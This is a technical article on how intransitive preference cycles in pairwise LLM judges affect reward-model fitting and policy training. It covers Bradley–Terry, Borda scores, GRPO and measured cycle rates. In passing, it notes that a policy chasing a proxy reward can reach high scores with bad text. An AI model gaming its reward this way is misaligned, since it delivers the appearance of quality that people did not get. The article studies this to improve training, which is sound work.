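# Intransitive pairwise judges and what training against them converges to

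## Pairwise judges, preference cycles and training a policy

A pairwise judge is a person or a model that reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use such judges to train large language models on qualities that no automatic test can check, such as whether a summary is clear or a travel plan is sensible. A judge's preferences may not form a ranking, because the judge may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is called a preference cycle, and preferences that contain one are intransitive. Training pushes a model toward the responses its judge prefers, so when those preferences form a cycle, it isn't obvious where training will end up.

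### How a model learns from judgements

Given a prompt x, a language model samples a response y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because it samples, one prompt can lead to many responses, and the model defines a probability distribution over them, π(y | x). In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical feedback on what it tries, such a distribution is called a policy. Here the policy is the model being trained.

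Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. Next, an annotator, or a language model in their place, compares pairs of responses and marks the better one in each. Developers use these preferences to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a single response and returns a numerical reward. Finally, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable.

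The reward is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that chases it hard enough can reach high scores with bad text. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as, the reference policy π_ref. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. With a weight τ on that charge, training maximises

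average reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats training on feedback as a kind of voting, gives a formula for the ideal policy. The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the response's score and τ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one response scores 0.1 above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 1.1 when τ is 1, and about 22,000 when τ is 0.01. A small error in the scores can therefore change the probabilities a lot when the penalty is weak.

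One common algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in work on mathematics problems. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt (64 in that work), and a reward model scores each. Response i, with score r_i, then receives the advantage

advantage_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

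Training raises the probability of a response's tokens when its advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Earlier methods trained a second large network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory. Adding 10 to every score in the group therefore has no effect, because only the differences between scores affect training.

### Scoring one response or comparing two

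A judge can supply the scores in two ways. A pointwise judge scores each response on its own. A pairwise judge compares two responses at a time, and a rule converts its verdicts into a score for each response, usually the share of comparisons it won.

Pointwise marks work well where an answer key exists, but research reports and holiday itineraries have none. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on such tasks, a policy's responses to a prompt become more alike as it improves, and the judge's marks fall within a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. In one example, a judge scored the same responses to a query repeatedly, and its marks for a single response varied about as much as the marks differed between responses.

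GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's marks. Four responses with marks of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do four responses with marks of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86. If a difference of 0.01 is only noise in the judge's marks, GRPO still trains the policy on it as strongly as on the differences of 0.3 in the first group.

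Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, add that a mark may not mean the same thing from one prompt to the next, and that a policy can reach full marks on the easy items in a marking scheme while the hard ones stop improving. They also trained a model of 7 billion parameters to write research reports, with eight responses per prompt and a larger model as judge, and changed only how the judge's feedback became a reward. After one pass through the data, the model trained with rewards from comparing all pairs scored 46.25 on a benchmark of research reports, against 42.79 for the best method with pointwise marks. After the second pass, the all-pairs method no longer led. It scored 50.57, while a variant of GRPO with pointwise marks scored 50.71 and plain GRPO scored 41.20. The same model judged both the training and the final test, so some of any gain may reflect a better fit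 to that judge's preferences.

*MatrixReward* (2026) provides a cleaner test of the format. The method fills a table of responses against marking criteria and computes a reward from it. The average score over four benchmarks was 63.02 when the table held pairwise judgements and 57.86 when it held independent marks. I don't think either experiment proves that comparison always wins, but both suggest that it works better for open-ended writing.

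People, too, find it easier to compare answers than to score them. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why the field grew up around relative feedback, and Lambert notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But a comparison only judges the answers relative to each other, so the winner may still be wrong if the loser was worse.

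Pairwise comparison also requires more judgments. A group of G responses needs G pointwise scores but G(G−1)/2 comparisons to cover every pair, which is 28 for a group of eight and 2,016 for a group of 64. These numbers double if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which concerns image generation, therefore uses comparisons to train the reward model and pointwise scores to train the policy. Pairwise verdicts can also be easier to sway. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested judges with distractors, which are features that appeal to a judge without making the response better. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores.

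### Preference functions and the Bradley–Terry model

The preference function P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that the judge prefers y to y′ on a given prompt. For a crowd of annotators, it is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a language model can also serve as the judge if it is shown a prompt with two numbered answers and asked which it prefers.

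The preference function is antisymmetric, meaning that P(y ≻ y′) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y), so a response ties with itself at 0.5. Judges can break this rule by favouring whichever answer comes first. Averaging a judge's preferences over both orders restores antisymmetry. If a judge picks A over B 90% of the time when A comes first and 70% of the time when A comes second, the averaged P(A ≻ B) is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues do much the same by adding a judge's scores from the two orders.

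Policies can play each other as well. The win rate of policy π against policy π′ is the average of P(y ≻ y′) when y comes from π and y′ from π′:

P(π ≻ π′) = E[P(y ≻ y′)], with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

A judge prefers one response to another if it chooses the first more than half the time. Its preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers y to y′ and y′ to y″, it also prefers y to y″. A Condorcet winner is a response that the judge prefers to every other response. With finitely many responses and no ties, transitive preferences always have a Condorcet winner.

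Reward models assume something stronger than transitivity. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score r and sets

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that probability to 0.73, and a two-point lead raises it to 0.88. To fit the scores, developers minimise the average of −log P(chosen ≻ rejected) over the collected comparisons. The formula uses only score differences, which suits GRPO because it subtracts the group's mean score anyway.

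The Bradley–Terry model also constrains how preferences combine. If the odds of a preference are P/(1 − P), the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. When P(A ≻ B) is 0.8 and P(B ≻ C) is 0.7, the odds are 4 and 2.33. Their product is 9.33, so A should beat C about 90% of the time. A judge with those two preferences that preferred A to C only 60% of the time would still be transitive, with A as its Condorcet winner, but it would not fit the model. For reasons like this, Munos and colleagues stress that single scores have problems beyond cycles.

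### Three responses with no winner

Now let the judge keep those two preferences and prefer C to A. Take one prompt, three responses, and

P(A ≻ B) = 0.8, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7, P(C ≻ A) = 0.6.

Antisymmetry supplies the rest of the table, which shows how often the response in each row beats the response in each column.

| | against A | against B | against C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
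| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Every row contains a number below 0.5, so every response loses to some other response and there is no Condorcet winner. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences either. The first requires r(A) > r(B), the second r(B) > r(C), and the third r(C) > r(A), which together would make r(A) greater than itself. Swamy and colleagues use the same argument to show that no reward function can explain a cycle. The argument doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry formula, or on how large or well trained the reward model is. Any method that gives each response one number and infers preferences from the order of the numbers must get at least one of the three pairs wrong.

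A policy that answers A half the time and B half the time beats a policy that always answers C, with a win rate of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, even though A alone loses to C. The same mixture wins only 35% of the time against a policy that always answers A.

### Where cycles come from

A cycle does not require a confused judge. The classic demonstration is Condorcet's paradox, which Pacuit (2012) lays out in the lecture slides *Voting Theory and Fair Division* with three voters:

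| | first choice | second choice | third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the two-to-one majorities form a cycle.

Pooling different people's preferences can create a cycle, and Halpern and colleagues point out that averaging annotators' preferences can do this. A single judge can also produce a cycle if it weighs several criteria, for instance if accuracy decides one comparison and style the next. Noise can produce one too, since a judge that compared three responses in pairs and tossed a coin for each pair would return a cycle one time in four.

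These sources can be distinguished. Coin-toss cycles fade if the judge repeats each comparison many times, because the underlying probabilities are all 0.5. Pooling can only produce cycles up to a certain strength, because a consistent voter's ranking agrees with at most two of the three links "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". In any crowd of such voters, the three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2. Condorcet's three voters reach that limit, with 2/3 for each link. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 2.1, so no crowd of consistent voters could produce them. At least one voter in ten would have to hold all three preferences, which means a cycle that strong has to come at least partly from inside individual judges.

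For training, the source of a preference cycle matters less at first than the fact that the judge's preferences supply the reward. Suppose a policy has learned to answer A every time. The judge prefers C to A, so the policy can gain by moving to C. It can then gain by moving to B, which the judge prefers to C, and again by returning to A, which the judge prefers to B. No response is best, which leaves open the question of where optimisation leads.

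## How often language-model judges produce cycles

Published cycle rates for language-model judges range from 0.25% to 67%. Much of that spread arises because researchers counted different things.

### Counting cycles

The most common measure of how often a judge produces cycles is the share of triples that form a cycle when the judge compares every pair in a set of responses to one prompt. A set of n responses contains n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, which is 4 for four responses, 56 for eight and 41,664 for 64.

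Win totals are enough to count them. A triple without a cycle has exactly one response that beats the other two, and a response with s wins plays that role in s(s − 1)/2 triples. Summing this over all responses gives the number of triples without a cycle, and the rest are cycles:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2.

For example, four responses with 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins contain 4 − 3 = 1 cycle. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) takes this formula from the statisticians Kendall and Smith, who used it to check whether a judge was reliable.

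Another measure is the share of sets of responses that contain at least one cycle, which grows quickly with the size of the set. Suppose a judge tosses a coin for every pair. Each triple then has a 25% chance of being a cycle, whatever the size of the set. A set of four responses has six pairs, and so 64 possible outcomes. Of these, 24 are rankings and the rest contain a cycle, so 62.5% of sets of four contain one, as do more than 99.9% of sets of eight.

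A low rate of cycles per triple can become a high rate per set. If 1% of triples were cyclic, independently of each other, 43% of sets of eight responses would contain a cycle. In practice, cycles cluster because triples share comparisons. If a judge ranks eight responses perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best, that one error creates six cyclic triples, one for each response in between.

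Both measures ignore how strong a preference is. If a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, it creates a cycle whether it prefers A to C 49% of the time or never. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a "soft" deviation. For each pair in a triple, the Bradley–Terry model predicts the win rate from those of the other two pairs. The deviation is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed win rates, averaged over the three pairs, and is zero when they all match. A positive value does not imply a cycle, because transitive preferences can also fail to fit the model.

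### GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo

Xu and colleagues tested two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four results. They chose trios of models by how far apart they were on AlpacaEval's leaderboard. In the widest trio, the models had win rates of 51.3%, 26.5% and 14.7% against the benchmark's standard opponent. In the closest trio, the rates were 26.5%, 25.6% and 22.1%.

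Their headline rates are 4.0 to 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21 to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. But these include more than cycles. Xu and colleagues treat any averaged preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and they count it as a violation if, say, A beats B and B ties with C but A only ties with C. Without the tie band, the rates fall a long way:

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
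| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| A far ahead of B, B and C close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| A and B close, C far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly chose by position. For over 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers flipped at least one of its three verdicts. Averaging the two orders put many of its preferences close to 0.5, inside the tie band, so its intransitivity rate of 21 to 23% mainly reflects its inability to tell the answers apart. Its soft deviation was about 0.26 for every trio, compared with 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo.

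For GPT-4-Turbo, violations were most common when all three models were close, on either count. In training, the judge compares several responses from the same policy, and *ArenaRL* reports that these responses become more alike as the policy improves. Rates measured on answers from different models may therefore be too low for late in training.

Cycles between whole models were much rarer. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. One appeared when they used a single call per comparison in a random order: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

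Even without cycles, rankings changed with the baseline, the model that all others are compared against. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. In one example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, with a win rate of 0.50, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also have a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but it had 0.72. Averaging over instructions can cause small gaps like this by itself, because an average of Bradley–Terry probabilities need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

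### Rates on newer judges

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, tested models from late 2025 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that supplies one good response and three worse ones for each prompt. The share of these sets of four that contained a cycle ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 62.5% if coin tosses decided each comparison. A set of four contains four triples, at most two of which can be cyclic, so if there were no ties these figures would correspond to between 1.3% and 4.1% of triples. This is similar to the range for GPT-4-Turbo on close models, though the tasks differ.

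The wording of the judge's prompt mattered more than the choice of model. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, four prompts gave these results:

| Prompt | Sets with a cycle | Agreement with the benchmark's preferred response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P2 | 6.7% | 85.7% |
| P5 | 6.3% | 84.2% |
| P3 | 5.7% | 82.0% |
| P4 | 2.3% | 76.8% |

The prompt with the fewest cycles was also the least accurate. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, because a cautious prompt leads the judge to declare more of them and their method ignores tied pairs when it looks for cycles. A judge that declared every pair a tie would have a cycle rate of zero and be useless, so a low rate is hard to interpret without the share of ties.

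*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) shows how much the rate of cycles depends on whether it is counted per triple of summaries or per document. Four judges, each either small or already old by then, compared every pair of eight machine-written summaries for each of 30 news documents, three times per pair. On coherence, one of four criteria, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one. The fourth column below gives the share of documents expected to have a cycle if cycles occurred independently across triples.

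| Judge | Triples that cycle | Documents with a cycle | Expected if independent | Cycles in the worst document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 36% | 2 of 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 55% | 4 of 56 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 71% | 8 of 56 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 90% | 17 of 56 |

Llama's cycles were spread almost evenly across documents, while Mistral's were concentrated in a few. In the worst of these, Mistral produced more than the 14 cycles that coin tosses would give on average. Llama had the highest share of documents with a cycle, 67%, when judging fluency. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, which gave the judge little basis for ranking them. Gupta and Kumar ran each comparison three times, so no pair appeared equally often in both orders, and position bias may have raised all of these rates.

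On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates look much higher at least partly because they exclude some triples. If B beats both A and C, neither result between A and C can create a cycle, so the paper treats the triple as untestable. Excluding such triples raises the rate, perhaps to as much as three times what it would be over all triples.

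### Reasoning, ties and pointwise marks

Two experiments found that judges produce more cycles when they think before answering. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the share of intransitive triples on MT-Bench, a set of 160 conversation prompts with six responses each. The judges either wrote a short explanation first or answered straight away. They saw each pair of responses in both orders, and the researchers either combined the verdicts from the two orders or averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders and took a single verdict.

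| Judge and method | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, a verdict from each order | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o, probabilities averaged first | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a verdict from each order | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, probabilities averaged first | 4.0% | 2.3% |

Reasoning raised the rate in every row, probably because it makes the judge overconfident. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's judgment on a pair was 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it. Once the judge has written an argument for one side, it puts almost all of its probability there, even if it started with only a slight lean. Xu and colleagues also found more violations with reasoning when they tested GPT-4-Turbo on their closest trio. The count rose from 68 to 153 out of 805, or from 23 to 47 without the tie band, even though the verdicts became more stable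 when the order changed. Both experiments asked ordinary chat models for some reasoning, so the result may not apply to judges trained to reason at length.

The method of combining the two orders had a larger effect. If a judge picks A in one order and B in the other, combining the verdicts gives a tie, even when the judge was nearly certain the first time and undecided the second. Averaging the probabilities preserves this difference in confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, averaging cut the rate from 23.4% to 4.0% without any change to the judge.

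Pointwise marks can't produce cycles if the method reduces them to one number per response, such as their average. Wang and colleagues also tried two pointwise methods that compare the whole distribution of a judge's possible marks. These can produce cycles because A's mark may usually be higher than B's, B's usually higher than C's, and C's usually higher than A's, as with intransitive dice. However, at most 0.6% of triples were intransitive under these methods. A judge can avoid cycles and still be wrong, for example by always giving longer responses higher marks.

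### Noise or structure

For training, it matters whether a judge's cycles are noise or a stable feature of its preferences. Noise pushes the policy in different directions from one comparison to the next, so much of it cancels out over many updates. Only a stable cycle, which pushes the same way every time, would keep a policy moving from A to C to B and back to A.

Liu and colleagues treat cycles as noise. Their model assumes that the responses have a true ranking, and that each verdict agrees with it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Suppose the judge wrongly prefers a response to one that ranks d places higher. Each of the d − 1 responses ranked between them forms a cycle with the pair if the judge compares it correctly with both, which happens with probability p². A correct verdict can be part of a cycle only if the judge gets another comparison in that cycle wrong.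 For mistakes that span most of a long ranking, a wrong verdict appears in about p/(1 − p) times as many cycles as a correct one, or nine times as many when p is 0.9. Under this model, cycles therefore help identify the verdicts that are most likely to be wrong.

The model also gives the share of verdicts that would have to be flipped at random to produce the measured cycle rates. With four responses and no ties, flipping 1.7% of verdicts would produce a cycle in 5.0% of sets, and flipping 2.9% would produce one in 8.2%. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the benchmark in 14.3% of comparisons under the prompt that gave a cycle rate of 6.7%. If its verdicts were wrong that often, independently of each other, about a third of the sets would contain a cycle. Most of its mistakes must therefore either be consistent with each other, as a steady preference for long responses would make them, or involve responses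 next to each other in the ranking, where a single error doesn't create a cycle.

Random noise could explain the cycles that Liu and colleagues found, but they assume this explanation without testing it. They acknowledge that real judges make more mistakes on hard prompts, and that a judge weighing accuracy against creativity could have truly intransitive preferences.

Position bias is harder to classify, because it is systematic but can look like noise. A judge that always picks the first response produces a cycle if it is shown A before B, B before C and C before A. If the order is random, each response in a pair is equally likely to win. In either case, averaging over both orders gives a win rate of 0.5 for every pair.

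Xu and colleagues tried to separate position bias from other causes. For GPT-4-Turbo and the closest trio, they split the instructions by whether all three verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped. There was 1 violation among the 217 instructions where they did, and 67 among the 588 where at least one verdict flipped. This doesn't prove that position bias caused the 67, because a swap is most likely to flip a verdict when two answers are close, and random mistakes are also more likely then. Better evidence is that averaging over both orders, instead of using a random one, cut GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, depending on the trio. Position bias therefore caused some of the violations, but most remained after averaging.

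Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's own criteria can also produce cycles, because some violations remain after a swap. But that conclusion rests on very few cases, one with their standard prompt and at most ten with the other prompts they tried.

Two other findings don't settle whether the cycles have structure. Gupta and Kumar say that the cycles are "not random noise" because they are concentrated in a few documents, although elsewhere they call them "sparse noise". Random mistakes would be concentrated too, since they are most common where the summaries are hardest to tell apart. Pokharel and colleagues had three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters compare households in need of housing and patients in an emergency department. The share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the number of cases grew, whereas a Bradley–Terry judge with evenly spaced scores would produce a shrinking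 share. However, they drew the smaller sets at random from the full set, and the average share in such subsets matches the share in the full set whatever causes the cycles.

In simulations with Bradley–Terry noise, judges with fewer cycles also gave rankings that agreed better from one run to the next. Among the real judges in the same experiments, Qwen2.5-7B gave the most repeatable rankings on all four datasets but had the most cycles on three of them. This would be expected if some of its cycles were stable, though three small judges are limited evidence.

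### Repeating the comparisons

A direct test is to repeat each comparison many times in both orders and see which cycles persist. The majority verdict for each pair isn't enough, because majorities of fair coin tosses form a cycle among three answers one time in four. The margins also have to be larger than chance would produce. With 100 independent judgments per pair, chance alone typically moves a win rate by about 0.05, so three links of 0.52 could easily be noise, but three links of 0.65 are hard to attribute to chance. If the links also appear within each order, position bias doesn't explain the cycle. The wording of the prompt should vary too, because a judge that always outputs its most probable answer will repeat an arbitrary choice nearly every time it sees the same text.

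Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ran a test of this kind on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared 50 items in each of four domains: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings, and sampled several answers for each.

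Chawla and colleagues then tested whether a single ranking with independent noise could explain the results. Under such a model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. They compared how far the preferences fell short of this with what sampling error would produce, and rejected the single noisy ranking in nearly every combination of model and domain. When they repeated the analysis with order and wording held fixed, the violations remained significant in all of those combinations.

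This rules out noise around one ranking as a full explanation, but the condition is stricter than transitivity. Win rates of 0.8 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C fail the test without forming a cycle. Cycles also occurred. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The experiment shows that language models can have structured cycles, but none of its four tasks involved judging responses to a prompt, so it doesn't show how many of a response judge's cycles are structured.

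Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them each time it answers, which could produce Condorcet's paradox within a single judge. This idea often predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ranking did, but it can't explain all the cycles. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and domain, the fitted mixture had effectively one ranking, even though the preferences were also significantly intransitive. As with Condorcet's voters, a mixture of rankings can't make a cycle's three links add up to more than 2, so a judge whose links reliably exceed that total must have some other source of cycles.

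## What a single score learns from cyclic preferences

Fitting a reward model gives each response a single score, even if the judge's preferences contain a cycle. In the earlier example, P(A ≻ B) = 0.8, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.6, so no set of scores can match the judge's preferences on all three pairs. The fitted model still scores one response highest, and which one depends on the comparisons in the data as well as on the judge.

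### When scores can match the majorities

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, with finitely many responses and no ties, scores can give the preferred response in every pair the higher score if and only if the preferences contain no cycle.

If a score r matches every pairwise preference, there can be no cycles, because a cycle would require r(A) > r(A). Conversely, if there are no cycles, we can construct such a score. We start at any response and repeatedly move to one that beats it. We never return to an earlier response, so we must eventually stop, and we can only stop at a response that beats all the others. We give that response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

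Checking triples is enough to tell whether a judge's preferences contain a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cyclic triple, so a judge with no cyclic triples has a complete ranking.

The theorem concerns only order, and even preferences without a cycle may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure the mismatch by adding the log-odds around a triple. Under the model, each log-odds is a difference between two scores, so the three must sum to zero. In the example they are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41, which sum to 2.64. If the judge instead preferred A to C 60% of the time, the cycle would disappear, but the sum would be 1.83 rather than zero.

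### How likely cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that at least three labelers each rank all n responses independently, and that a majority vote decides each pair. The rankings come from a Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. A labeler picks the first place with probability proportional to the weights, then the second place from the remaining responses, and so on. If the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, then

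probability of at least one cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

where the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of labelers and the bounds.

In the simplest case, with three equally weighted labelers, any given triple of responses has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. If the responses are divided into non-overlapping triples, whose outcomes are independent, the chance that none of these forms a cycle is 30% for 64 responses and 0.3% for 300. The chance of no cycles at all is even lower, because this calculation ignores the vast majority of triples.

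However, these cycles come mostly from having few labelers. In a Luce model, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the exact probability that a labeler ranks one response above another. With enough labelers, the majority would therefore prefer the response with the higher weight in each pair, and the cycles would vanish unless some weights were equal. The theorem describes small panels that compare many responses and doesn't imply that any individual judge has stable cyclic preferences.

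Language-model judges are also far from the theorem's assumptions. They usually compare pairs without producing a full ranking, and repeated calls to one judge share its biases, so they aren't independent labelers. The recent judges tested on RewardBench 2 had cycles in roughly 1.3% to 4.1% of triples, below the 5.6% expected from three labelers who rank at random. Even at those rates, a large set of responses will probably contain a cycle, but that may not matter much, because a cycle among bad responses is harmless if some other response beats them all. Under the theorem's assumptions, the chance of having a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other, also falls towards zero, but much more slowly, roughly like 1/√n with three labelers.

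### What the Bradley–Terry fit does with a cycle

Suppose that the data contain unlimited comparisons, spread equally over all pairs, and that each response can receive any score. Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The fit minimises the sum of −P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all ordered pairs. The derivative of this sum with respect to r(y) is

Σ_z [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

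Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z P(y ≻ z).

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for y, and the right side is the number y actually gets on average. The fit can be wrong about every pair as long as these totals match.

The condition also determines the ranking. Counting a tie of y with itself adds 0.5 to both sides and makes the left side the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. This average is the Borda score, named after an 18th-century voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the two rankings are equivalent for reward models, and Halpern and colleagues trace the matching condition to work by Zermelo that predates Bradley and Terry. The equivalence requires that each response's score can vary independently. *Axioms for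 AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward restricted to a linear function of fixed features can't always reproduce the Borda ranking.

In the running example, A wins 80% of its comparisons with B and 40% of those with C, so its Borda score is 0.6. B and C both have Borda scores of 0.45, so they get equal values of r, which we can set to 0. The condition for A then becomes σ(r(A)) = 0.6, which gives r(A) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

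| Pair | Judge's preference | Fitted prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
| A over C | 40% | 60% |

The model predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, but A actually loses 60% of the time. It also misses the judge's clear preference for B over C. Its average loss is 0.680, barely better than the 0.693 from predicting 50% for every pair. Predicting the true probabilities would give a loss of 0.595.

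A larger network can't close that gap of 0.085. Dong and colleagues split such a gap into two parts. The first is the loss from features that fail to distinguish some responses. The second is the disagreement that remains among the responses the network can distinguish, which no score can fit. Richer features shrink the first part but can expose more cycles and so enlarge the second. For example, if the features don't distinguish B from C, A wins 60% of its comparisons against the merged pair. A score can fit that rate perfectly, so the whole 0.085 belongs to the first part. If the features distinguish all three responses, the cycle appears and the same 0.085 belongs to the second part.

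Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated data and on human preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added dimensions to the features, the first part fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Any rise in the total must have a cause besides cycles, such as incomplete fitting or richer features that lose some of the coarser ones' distinctions. If the richer features kept them all, the network could ignore the extra detail and do at least as well.

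### How the data choose the favourite

Preference data rarely cover every pair equally. Suppose the data include no comparisons of A with C. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the other two pairs exactly, ranks A first, and predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. If the missing pair is A and B instead, B ranks first, and if it is B and C, C ranks first. In all three cases, the data contain no sign of a cycle.

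The mix of responses affects the fit even if every pair appears. Munos and colleagues show that when both responses in a pair come from the same policy, the fit matches each response's average win rate against that policy. The Borda score then gives more weight to opponents that the policy produces often. The table below applies this to the running example, with comparisons between identical responses counted as ties.

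| Responses in the data | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third each | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.47 | A |
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.56 | C |
| 10% A, 80% B, 10% C | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.35 | A |
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.49 | B |

When one response dominates the data, the response that beats it gets the highest score. Developers who collect new comparisons from each trained policy and refit the reward model could therefore see the top-scoring response change from A to C, then to B, then back to A, even though the judge never changed. Munos and colleagues prove that the scores must depend to some extent on how often each response appears in the data whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce the preferences exactly. A model that takes both responses as input avoids this problem in principle, because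 the correct answer for a pair doesn't depend on how often the pair appears.

Paraphrases can have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues warn that a language model may express one answer in many slightly different ways, and that a reward model can treat the number of versions as meaningful. If the data contain one version each of A and B but three of C, the Borda scores of A and B are 0.50 and 0.56, so the two extra paraphrases of C make B the favourite.

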